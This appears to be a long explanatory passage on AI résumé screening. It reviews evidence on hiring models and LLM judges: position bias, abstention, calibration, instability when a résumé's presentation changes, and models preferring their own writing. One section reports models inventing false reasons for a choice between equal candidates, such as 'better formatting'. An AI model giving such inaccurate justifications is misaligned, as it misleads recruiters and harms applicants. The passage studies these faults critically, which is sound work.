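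By 2015, according to RNZ, Amazon had realized that the tool treated men and women differently. The account doesn't describe how the company found this out, but the sources knew which words raised or lowered a score. This suggests that somebody had looked inside the models, which a recruiter who saw only the star ratings could not have done. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, adds that the team tried to stop the software from using such signals but concluded that it could not prevent new forms of discrimination. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

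Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. Its statement could still be true if recruiters saw the recommendations but did not rely on them. There is no public evidence that anyone lost or gained a job because of the tool, and the claims about unqualified candidates come from people who spoke anonymously.

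### How well any selection method works

A screening model shouldn't have to meet a standard that no other selection method meets. Personnel psychologists measure a method's validity as the correlation between applicants' results on it and their later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

These psychologists faced a version of the selective labels problem long before anyone used machine learning to hire. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores are close together, and the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward, which is called correcting for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the consequences of a 2022 review in which Sackett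 and others found flaws in these corrections. Many earlier corrected correlations had been too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

The revision also changed which method ranked first. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that structured interviews may predict performance better than cognitive ability tests. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on the 2023 article, say the broader finding reverses the received wisdom that methods tailored to a particular job offer no general advantage.

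The revised correlations below are second-hand, taken from StudySmart's *Revisiting selection systems*, a set of study notes on the 2023 article. The last column gives the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the better result would also do the job better. This chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π for a correlation r, assuming both results and performance follow a bell curve.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Pairs in the right order |
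|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |

Even the best method in the table puts more than a third of pairs in the wrong order, so an employer who finds one unsuitable person on a short list has learned very little about the software.

Empirically keyed biodata is a questionnaire about an applicant's background, in which the points for each answer depend on how people who gave that answer performed in the past. Trained screening models are a newer form of the same general approach. Biodata's place near the top of the table suggests that this approach can work well when the label is performance.

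When a model is trained on a weaker label, such as interview ratings, its own errors add to those in the label. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with interview ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.42 with job performance. If the scores are related to performance only through the ratings, they correlate with performance at 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 and rank the better performer higher in about 57% of pairs. A model can do better than this if it averages out the inconsistencies of many interviewers, and one field experiment found signs of this effect.

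### When imperfect records are good enough

The experiment in Cowgill's 2020 paper took place at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, with a job offer as the label. Its designers ignored the selective labels problem and counted applicants who had never been interviewed as failures, along with those who had failed an interview. On the evidence so far, the model should have copied the recruiters' habits.

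The model scored about 40,000 new applications over roughly a year and picked out about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of the 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, so they could not favor the model's choices.

Human screeners on their own interviewed about 50% of the model's picks. Automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, and the remaining 20% or so withdrew. If the coin split the 800 picks evenly, there were about 120 extra interviews. Cowgill compared the number of offers in the two halves and calculated that 37% of these extra candidates passed, which would be about 44 people.

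They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had chosen. About 87% of those who received an offer accepted it, which was 18% above the comparison group according to the paper's abstract and about 15% above according to its results. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Cowgill acknowledges that lines of code are a crude measure, although colleagues at the company reviewed each contribution before accepting it.

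This experiment is stronger evidence than a held-out test, because the company interviewed people whom its screeners would have rejected. But it covers only one job at one location, and the 2020 paper is an unfinished draft. Two of its comparisons have "X%" in place of a number, and the section on why the model succeeded has a heading but no text. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the experiment among his selected publications, papers under review or work in progress.

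In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) argues that the result arose because the company's screeners were inconsistent. In a simple example, recruiters repeatedly choose between an applicant from a large firm and one from a small firm. The small-firm applicant would pass the interview 60% of the time and the large-firm applicant 30% of the time, but the recruiters prefer large firms. They occasionally choose the small-firm applicant for arbitrary reasons, such as their mood that day. The model learns from which applicants received offers, and anyone who wasn't interviewed counts as a failure.

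| How often recruiters choose the small-firm applicant | Small-firm applicants who get an offer | Large-firm applicants who get an offer | Model's choice | Recruiters' pass rate | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 6% | 27% | Large firm | 33% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Small firm | 42% | 60% |

In the first row, the model turns the recruiters' preference into a fixed rule and does slightly worse than they did, because it never makes the lucky exceptions they made. In the second, the exceptions are common enough for the model to learn that applicants from small firms are better, and it does much better than the recruiters. The result changes from the first kind to the second when recruiters choose the small-firm applicant a third of the time. The model needs fewer exceptions when the real difference between the applicants is larger.

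Because inconsistent decisions are hard to predict, the theory implies that a model that improves on the recruiters' decisions can get a mediocre result when tested on historical records, while one that copies their mistakes can get an excellent result. Training on careful experts' decisions may also produce a worse model than training on erratic experts' decisions, if the careful experts consistently overlook the same good applicants. All of this depends on the recruiters' exceptions to their usual choices being random. If recruiters chose only the small-firm applicants with outstanding references, and the references weren't in the data, the model would overrate the other small-firm applicants.

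Other evidence also suggests that trained models outperform recruiters in some settings. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, reports a field experiment in which an AI assessment of recorded interviews predicted applicants' later success in the labor market substantially better than human recruiters did. Later success is a better check than another interview decision because it does not depend on the judgment of the recruiters who assessed the applicants.

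Before training a model, an employer can get some idea of whether its hiring records are adequate by having several recruiters independently judge the same past applications. If the recruiters often disagree, the records may include enough people who were hired by one recruiter but would have been rejected by others for a model to learn from. If they all reject the same people, the records contain almost no evidence of how those people would have performed, and collecting more of the same records won't help.

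## How reliably language models judge résumés

An employer whose hiring records are no use for training can still screen with an LLM, because its developers have already trained it on other text. This avoids the problem of the wrong label, but it leaves the employer without even a misleading test result. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen with general-purpose LLMs without adapting them to hiring, though they note that reliable figures are hard to get.

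### Scoring one résumé or choosing between two

Developers can send the model one résumé at a time and ask for a score, or send two and ask which candidate is better. The prompt normally contains the job description, one or both résumés, instructions for judging them, and the required answer format. Castleman and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial hiring assistant and gave it two résumés and the job description. The model had to write one or two sentences of justification, then answer "first", "second" or "abstain".

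Scoring the 1,000 payroll applications separately takes 1,000 requests. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2), so a product would more likely use a sorting method that needs about 9,000 comparisons. Sorting works only if the model's answers are consistent. If it ranks Ann above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Ann, no order fits all three answers, and who comes first depends on which pairs the software happened to compare. Separate scores always give an order, but the model has to apply the same standard to every résumé without comparing it with the others.

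An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking a likely one. Training has made well-formed replies to instructions very likely, so a prompt that requires a score and a reason almost always produces both, even if the résumé doesn't contain enough evidence for either. Readers can't tell from the style of the answer whether the résumé supports it, because the same process writes "has strong payroll experience" whether or not the résumé mentions payroll.

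### Pairs with a known answer

When GPT-4 rated 736 résumés from real job openings, its ratings correlated only slightly with human ratings, although asking it to reason step by step improved them. Employers therefore can't treat the two kinds of rating as interchangeable. The comparison doesn't show which ratings are wrong, because recruiters who spend half a minute on a résumé may not judge it reliably either.

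Castleman and colleagues avoided the need for a human standard by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design. They collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and used LLMs to list the required and preferred qualifications for each. An LLM then wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. It made a weaker candidate by removing k required qualifications at random, where k was 1, 2 or 3, and a stronger one by adding k preferred qualifications. In the payroll vacancy, a pair with k = 1 might be two accountants who differ only in that one has never run a payroll.

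The researchers also made equal pairs by rewording the base résumé without changing its qualifications. They then gave the two versions names or awards that suggested applicants of different races or sexes. Neither candidate is better, so the right answer is to abstain from choosing.

They scored the models on two measures. Let S be the set of unequal pairs, with c⁺ for the stronger candidate, c⁻ for the weaker one and P for the model's answer. Then

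criterion validity = (pairs in S where P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺) / (all pairs in S)

Let E be the set of equal pairs, with a and b for the two candidates. Then

discriminant validity = (pairs in E where P(a, b) = abstain) / (all pairs in E)

A good screener needs to do well on both, because a model that always abstained would score 0 on the first and a perfect 1 on the second.

The table shows criterion validity, as a percentage, for the nine models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one set of résumés and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other, in case models favor their own writing. Each cell gives the result for Claude's set first.

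| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 94%, 96% | 98%, 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74%, 82% | 93%, 97% | 96%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73%, 84% | 90%, 96% | 95%, 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66%, 73% | 84%, 93% | 91%, 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 74%, 77% | 73%, 81% |
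| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

Six of the nine models scored above 95% on at least one set when candidates differed by three qualifications, but none reached 95% on either set when they differed by only one. Castleman and colleagues expect small differences to be common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the first column may matter most in practice.

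An employer cannot tell from the averages how often a model overlooks an essential qualification, because the test gives every qualification equal weight. An accountant who has never run a payroll counts as missing one qualification, and so does one who has merely left out her passion for new technology.

### When a product forbids abstention

Llama 3.3 70B rarely chose the weaker candidate, even though its criterion validity on one set was below the 50% that choosing at random would give. About 94% of its errors were abstentions, and the median for the nine models was 93%. The figures for software engineering jobs show how different two models with similar scores can be. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

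| Model | Chose the stronger | Abstained | Chose the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger candidate about equally often. But Llama 3.3 70B was right in 72 of the 74 pairs where it made a choice, compared with 74 of 88 for the smaller model. A recruiter could use the larger model's answers and review the pairs it left undecided herself.

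A product that has to deliver ten names usually can't let the model abstain. If its developers remove that option, the model has to choose in the 26% of pairs where it would have declined. If it has no real preference in those pairs and gets half of them right, it picks the weaker candidate in 2% + 13% = 15% of all pairs, up from 2%. The recruiter can't see the change, because these forced choices look the same as any others.

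When a model is forced to choose between two candidates it rates as equal, its choice may depend on their order rather than chance. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 1,240 pairs each. When ties were allowed, seven of the models declared one at least 94% of the time. When they had to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

Asking the model to score each applicant separately has a similar effect, since it has to give a number even to an applicant it cannot assess. If it gives two applicants the same number, the software has to break the tie by some other rule, such as the order in which the applications arrived.

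### Invented reasons

Some models chose between equally qualified candidates when they should have abstained. For software engineering jobs, discriminant validity was 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.98 for GPT-5, but only 0.72 for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models did worse when the résumés mentioned awards or organizations that revealed race or sex than when only the names suggested it.

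The models also had to justify these choices. Castleman and colleagues read some of the answers and found that a model would sometimes acknowledge that the candidates were equally qualified, then choose one for a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. The researchers suspect that training models to answer decisively causes this.

A false reason like this can do more harm than a score alone. A recruiter who reads "better formatting" can compare the two résumés, but she has to suspect the reason first. If the model had written "stronger background in payroll", she would have less reason to check, because the claim sounds relevant to the job.

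The wording of the prompt also changes how readily a model abstains. Castleman and colleagues repeated the software engineering test with two prompts meant to have the same meaning as the original, one rephrased by a person and the other by an LLM. The average effect was small, but some models changed a lot. With the person's version, the criterion validity of Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89, because it abstained much more often, whether or not it should have. With the LLM's version, the discriminant validity of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.95 to 0.72. An employer who picks a model for its published results but writes a new prompt may therefore get quite different results.

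### How well the pairs represent real applicants

An LLM wrote these résumés to fit the job description, which probably makes them easier to judge than real ones. To check this, Castleman and colleagues took résumés that job seekers had posted anonymously on Reddit, added any required qualifications that were missing, and then created stronger and weaker versions as before. Average criterion validity for software engineering jobs fell by 0.09. GPT-5 fell from 0.94 to 0.87 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.72 to 0.43, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 0.90. The drop came from abstentions, which rose by 0.10 on average. The check used only ten résumés for each of two target jobs. An LLM still edited them, so validity could be even lower for unedited applications.

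However, some of the errors may be defensible. In one pair, the stronger candidate's résumé differed only by a summary sentence about being driven by "technical curiosity and passion". Six of the nine models abstained, and a sensible recruiter might do the same, since anybody can write that sentence. Across the test, average criterion validity was about 0.67 when the added skill appeared only in the summary and 0.83 when it appeared in the body of the résumé.

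In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which Castleman and colleagues count as a mistake. But the job description accepted "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree, so the second candidate may have met the requirement too.

In a third example, the stronger résumé gains a line about introducing automation but loses one about managing service agreements and project budgets. A model that treats this as a trade-off is correct. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, but swapping one line for another can still leave doubtful cases. The true error rates at k = 1 could therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

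### The same candidate on a different page

A model should also give the same answer when an applicant presents the same facts differently. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, using small open models, which anyone can download and run. They used O\*NET, a database of occupations and the skills they require, to invent six candidates for each of 17 occupations. Two were qualified, two borderline and two underqualified.

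The researchers wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé. The first was an ordinary résumé with bullet points. The others added redundant sentences, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing tool would, or imitated the jumbled text that faulty extraction produces. A program rejected any version that lost a fact or gained a skill, which left 505 of the 510 résumés. Each model then scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores afterwards, so the order of candidates in a prompt could not affect the results.

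The best of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its decisions changed when only the presentation changed. Mistral 7B scored the stronger candidate higher in 64.4% of pairs, and 41.4% of its decisions changed with the presentation. Across the models' main results, the proportion of changed decisions ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

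Chen and Xiao describe these changes as reversals, but their definition is wider than that word suggests. A decision can be that the first candidate is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal, and any move from one of these to another counts. Another of their figures suggests that many of the changes involved ties. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and without ties it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that switch places. If 29.6% of pairs had truly switched, τ would be about

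1 − 2 × 0.296 ≈ 0.41

The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.755. So a new layout probably reversed the ranking less often than the headline figure suggests, although a move into or out of a tie can still decide who gets tenth place on a short list.

A changed decision can also be the right one, because the new presentation may correct an earlier mistake. In a fifth of the comparisons, the two candidates were at the same level, so a slight change in either score could change the decision. The figure measures instability, and the 78.1% is the better guide to accuracy.

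Stability alone is little evidence that a method judges résumés well. Two keyword methods changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions after the résumés were rewritten, but they gave the stronger candidate the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs. Chen and Xiao point out that the test favored keyword methods on stability, since most of the rewritten résumés kept the phrases they search for.

For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, simulated extraction errors changed 47.2% of decisions, AI-style polish changed 40.4%, and redundant sentences changed 25.2%. The result for extraction errors suggests that a jumbled page can hurt a candidate even if every fact survives extraction. Whether models prefer AI-written text is a separate question.

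### Who comes first in the prompt

When a model compares two candidates, the order in which they are presented can affect its choice. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of invented résumés for 70 professions and asked them to choose the more qualified candidate. In 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. This preference was statistically significant in 21 of the models, and the other tended to choose the second candidate.

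The same split would arise if position alone determined 27% of the decisions and the rest divided evenly, because 0.27 + 0.73 / 2 = 0.635. If a product always puts the earlier application first, people who apply early gain an advantage unrelated to their ability.

The résumés in each pair were closely matched, and Rozado had no independent knowledge of which was better. His result therefore shows what models do when candidates are similar, and he notes that position might matter less when one is clearly stronger. The models also chose candidates with female names 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same résumés one by one, the difference in scores between male and female candidates was negligible.

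Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) also found an effect of position in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any effect of race or sex that they measured. The models called a tie when the two applications had identical content and a tie was allowed.

A test of more recent models found that position bias can also favor candidates listed later, which makes it harder to correct than if every model favored the first.

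### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are out of date. The nine that Castleman and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Rozado's 22 include older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larger and newer models generally did better in Castleman and colleagues' test, so the latest ones would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the same pairs, but they may still have the other faults.

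Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, applied the same approach to four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of 14 job descriptions from the Indian labor market, they made 15 versions of a résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts who reviewed the material agreed with the intended order of candidates 81% of the time on average, so the ground truth was open to some dispute.

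All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate was listed second, the opposite of what Rozado found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate was listed first. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, which may explain some of the times they didn't pick the stronger candidate. When the prompt contained four candidates, the strongest was most likely to be picked when listed last.

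A developer can deal with this by asking about each pair twice, once in each order, and accepting the answer only if it stays the same. This doubles the cost and leaves some pairs undecided, which the product must then handle.

Scoring résumés separately prevents their order from affecting the result, and Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail judgments did. For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when they asked the same model only whether to short-list the candidate, its answer was yes every time for every version, including the one that lacked three required qualifications.

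The right cut-off score depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated each model's own short-list decisions from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. If an employer sets a cut-off of 60 for one model and later switches to another, the software will run as before, but 60 may have changed from a strict standard to a lenient one.

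The researchers also tested a checklist, in which the model had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably noticed qualifications that the researchers added. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the detection rate ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A checklist looks like the safest format because a recruiter can check every item, but one that fails to flag a missing requirement makes an unsuitable candidate look thoroughly vetted.

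### Repeated scores

If a model's mistakes were random, having it score the same résumé several times would expose them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested this by sending identical résumés to 13 model variants more than once. On average, all 13 could tell highly qualified, well qualified and underqualified candidates apart, but their consistency varied widely. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was close to zero for some variants and reached 29.5% for one variant on an underqualified résumé. If the average score were 50, that would mean a standard deviation of about 15 points, enough for a weak applicant to outscore better ones in some runs.

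Averaging repeated scores reduces this kind of error, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. The average of 25 independent scores has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single score, so 15 points would shrink to 3.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) shows how often a model can repeat the same error, in a task outside hiring. A model read fans' written comments about an event and predicted the rating each fan had given. Over three runs on 11,020 sets of comments, 80.9% received the same prediction every time, and the correlation between runs was 0.992. Yet the predictions agreed with the fans' actual ratings only 67% of the time. If that rate holds for the same comments, at least 14% of them got the same wrong prediction in all three runs. An employer who saw only such a high correlation between runs would overrate the system.

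Using several different models is a better check, because when two models disagree about a candidate, at least one is wrong. In *AutoScreen-FW*, three LLMs judged the same résumés, and their final judgments differed for 39% of them. Agreement is less reassuring, because models can make the same mistakes. Castleman and colleagues report that when their three best models could not abstain, their errors coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

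### Confidently wrong

A model can also give a confidence score with each answer. If the scores were well calibrated, answers given 90% confidence would be right nine times out of ten, and the software could send low-confidence cases to a person. Most research on this has studied other judgments, such as picking the better of two answers or search results, but those tasks are similar to choosing between two résumés.

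*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a model's stated probability that option A was better than option B with how often A really was better, over 490 pairs.

| Average stated probability that A is better | How often A was better |
|---|---|
| 17% | 12% |
| 29% | 41% |
| 43% | 53% |
| 69% | 46% |
| 88% | 76% |

The fourth row is the most troubling because the model clearly preferred A in these cases, yet A was better less than half the time. The highest-confidence row was more useful, since A was usually better, but the model was wrong about twice as often as its confidence implied.

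Developers can also read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. These were less accurate, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.12 for stated probabilities. In the group where token probabilities gave A an average 3% chance of being better, A was better 31% of the time. Token probabilities partly measure how sure the model is of the next word given what it has already written, rather than how likely its judgment is to be right.

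In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged which of two texts was more relevant to a search. One model, Gemma, had an average confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. That gap is too small for a confidence threshold to reliably separate right judgments from wrong ones. The models also judged each pair in both orders and contradicted themselves on about 24% to 45% of pairs. In around three-quarters of these contradictions, confidence was above 0.95 both times. A hiring product with the same flaw could rank Ann above Ben with 95% confidence, then reverse the ranking with the same confidence when their résumés are swapped.

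A model's confidence is sometimes useful. *PRECISE* (2026) found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model, gave nearly all relevant search results a confidence of at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. The difference may be due to the task's difficulty, since telling a relevant document from an irrelevant one is often easier than choosing between two plausible ones. In hiring, confidence might therefore help to distinguish accountants from chefs but help little in distinguishing an accountant who has run a payroll from one who hasn't.

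Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a way to make abstention more dependable. Their method asks about each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. It then converts the average p into entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even split:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the model gives Ann a 95% chance of being the better candidate when her résumé comes first, and 15% when it comes second. The first answer alone looks fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.29. The average of the two answers is 55%, with an entropy of 0.99, so the method abstains.

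To decide how much entropy to allow, the developers run the method on cases with known answers and choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted judgments below a set limit. With a limit of 10%, Badshah and colleagues measured error rates of 9.7% to 9.9%. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler methods did under the same limit.

The tests used general benchmarks, not résumés, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. To set the threshold for hiring, an employer would need pairs of applicants in which the better candidate is already known, and would probably have to construct them, as Castleman and colleagues did. A threshold set on pairs that differ by three qualifications would be too lenient for applicants who differ by one.

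## Applications written with AI or to please the screener

Researchers, not job seekers, wrote or altered most of the résumés in the tests above. Once real applicants learn or guess which wording a screener scores highly, they use it, and unsuitable applicants can do this as easily as suitable ones. The score then separates the two groups less well, even though the software hasn't changed.

The wording of an application is useful evidence only while it takes effort to produce. The economist Michael Spence proposed in 1973 that a signal can reveal ability if able people find it easier to send than others do. Galdin and Silbert (2025) apply this theory to job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*. A letter that responds to the details of an advertisement takes time to write, and they argue that good workers have more reason to spend that time. A writing tool that produces such a letter in seconds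 removes the effort for everyone.

### A higher average and a worse short list

Suppose last year's applicants for the payroll job wrote their own applications. The 950 unsuitable applicants scored 60 on average and the 50 suitable ones scored 70. This year, all 1,000 applicants paste the advertisement into the same writing tool. The unsuitable applicants average 80 and the suitable ones 82. In both years, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

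| | Own writing | Same writing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of suitable applicants | 70 | 82 |
| Average score of unsuitable applicants | 60 | 80 |
| Average score of all applicants | 60.5 | 80.1 |
| Score needed for the top ten | about 75 | about 92 |
| Suitable people in the top ten, on average | 8.5 | 1.3 |

The employer can see the third and fourth rows, which make this year's applicants look much better than last year's. Only someone who knew the ground truth could fill in the last row. A fixed minimum score doesn't help either, because a minimum of 80 would have let through about one applicant last year and lets through about 508 this year.

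The tool added 20 points to the unsuitable applicants' scores but only 12 to those of the suitable applicants, who were already using many of the phrases that the software rewards. If it had added 20 points to every application, the ranking would have stayed the same.

### When the judge wrote the résumé

The applicant's writing tool and the employer's screener may be the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favors text it wrote. They started with 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, which job seekers in 24 occupations had written before LLMs became common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé, gave the rest to a model, and asked it for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They then gave the same model only the old and new summaries, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger candidate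 without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

Xu and colleagues define self-preference as a gap between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(chosen | the judge wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

The judge must choose one of the two versions, so a gap of 82% means it chooses its own 91 times in 100 and the other 9 times. Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often, with gaps from 26% to 98%.

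Part of this gap could simply mean that the models write better summaries than people do. To remove the effect of quality, the researchers fitted a regression that took account of each summary's length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and of its similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining effect of having written the summary, the adjusted gap is

(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives the 82% gap. In a second experiment, the models only polished the applicant's own summary and were told to keep every claim the same. The table shows the adjusted gaps, with the last column calculated from the paper's coefficients.

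| Judge | Wrote a new summary | Polished the old summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because a new summary can contain different facts. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version mentions a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher and nursing aide, all taken from further down the résumé. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. A real screener would usually see the whole résumé, which includes those facts either way, so the effect may be smaller.

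Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges considered the applicant's version better. This supports the claim that the models are biased towards their own writing, although each person judged only 30 pairs.

It is less clear that the models favored their own summaries specifically. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own over those of either rival. Only DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over both rivals', with adjusted gaps of 12% and 15.5%. Much of the effect may therefore reflect a preference for a style that many LLMs share. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because it never had a model compare a human summary with one written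 by a different model. An applicant who writes without AI would face a similar disadvantage under either explanation.

### From preference to short list

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated short-listing 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. Each time, they entered both versions of five people's summaries, and the model picked four of the ten. Averaged over three models, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the short list, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

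The paper doesn't define these percentages precisely. If "60% more likely" is a ratio of the two chances, the AI versions filled about 2.5 of the four places. If it is the gap between the two versions' shares of the places, the AI versions filled 3.2. An unbiased judge would have given them two on average.

The simulation also contained no unsuitable candidates, since every AI-written entry described the same person as a human-written one. Xu and colleagues plausibly warn that the bias could advance less-qualified candidates, but they did not test how large a difference in qualifications it can outweigh. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, but the larger ones mostly had the stronger bias, so there's no reason to assume that newer models are free of it.

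The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little self-preference.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
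| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

According to the abstract, simple measures can reduce the bias by more than 50%. The vote reduced it by that much for all three models, but the instruction did so only for Llama 3.3 70B.

The vote may be less effective than it looks. If the two small models chose at random, the large model would be outvoted only when both disagreed with it, and this alone would halve any gap, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. It would also make a good judge less accurate. One that picked the more suitable of two candidates 97% of the time would, after the vote, be right only 73.5% of the time. The paper measures how much the vote reduces the bias but not how well it identifies the better candidate, and an employer would need to know both before adopting it.

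### Is it wrong to prefer better writing?

Preferring good writing makes sense if the job involves writing, but the screener should then judge what the applicant can write on the job with the tools the employer allows. In any field, clear writing can also make real qualifications easier for a screener to find. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites an earlier study in which non-generative writing assistance helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Satisfaction should have fallen if the assistance had mainly made weak workers look capable.

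A difference in scores is easier to call an error when both versions of an application contain the same facts. Replacing "did the monthly wages" with "managed end-to-end payroll operations" does not make a payroll accountant better at payroll. If her score rises by ten points, at least one of the two scores is an inaccurate measure of her ability. The error harms the employer if it ranks someone who cannot run a payroll above someone who can.

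### What a tailored letter used to reveal

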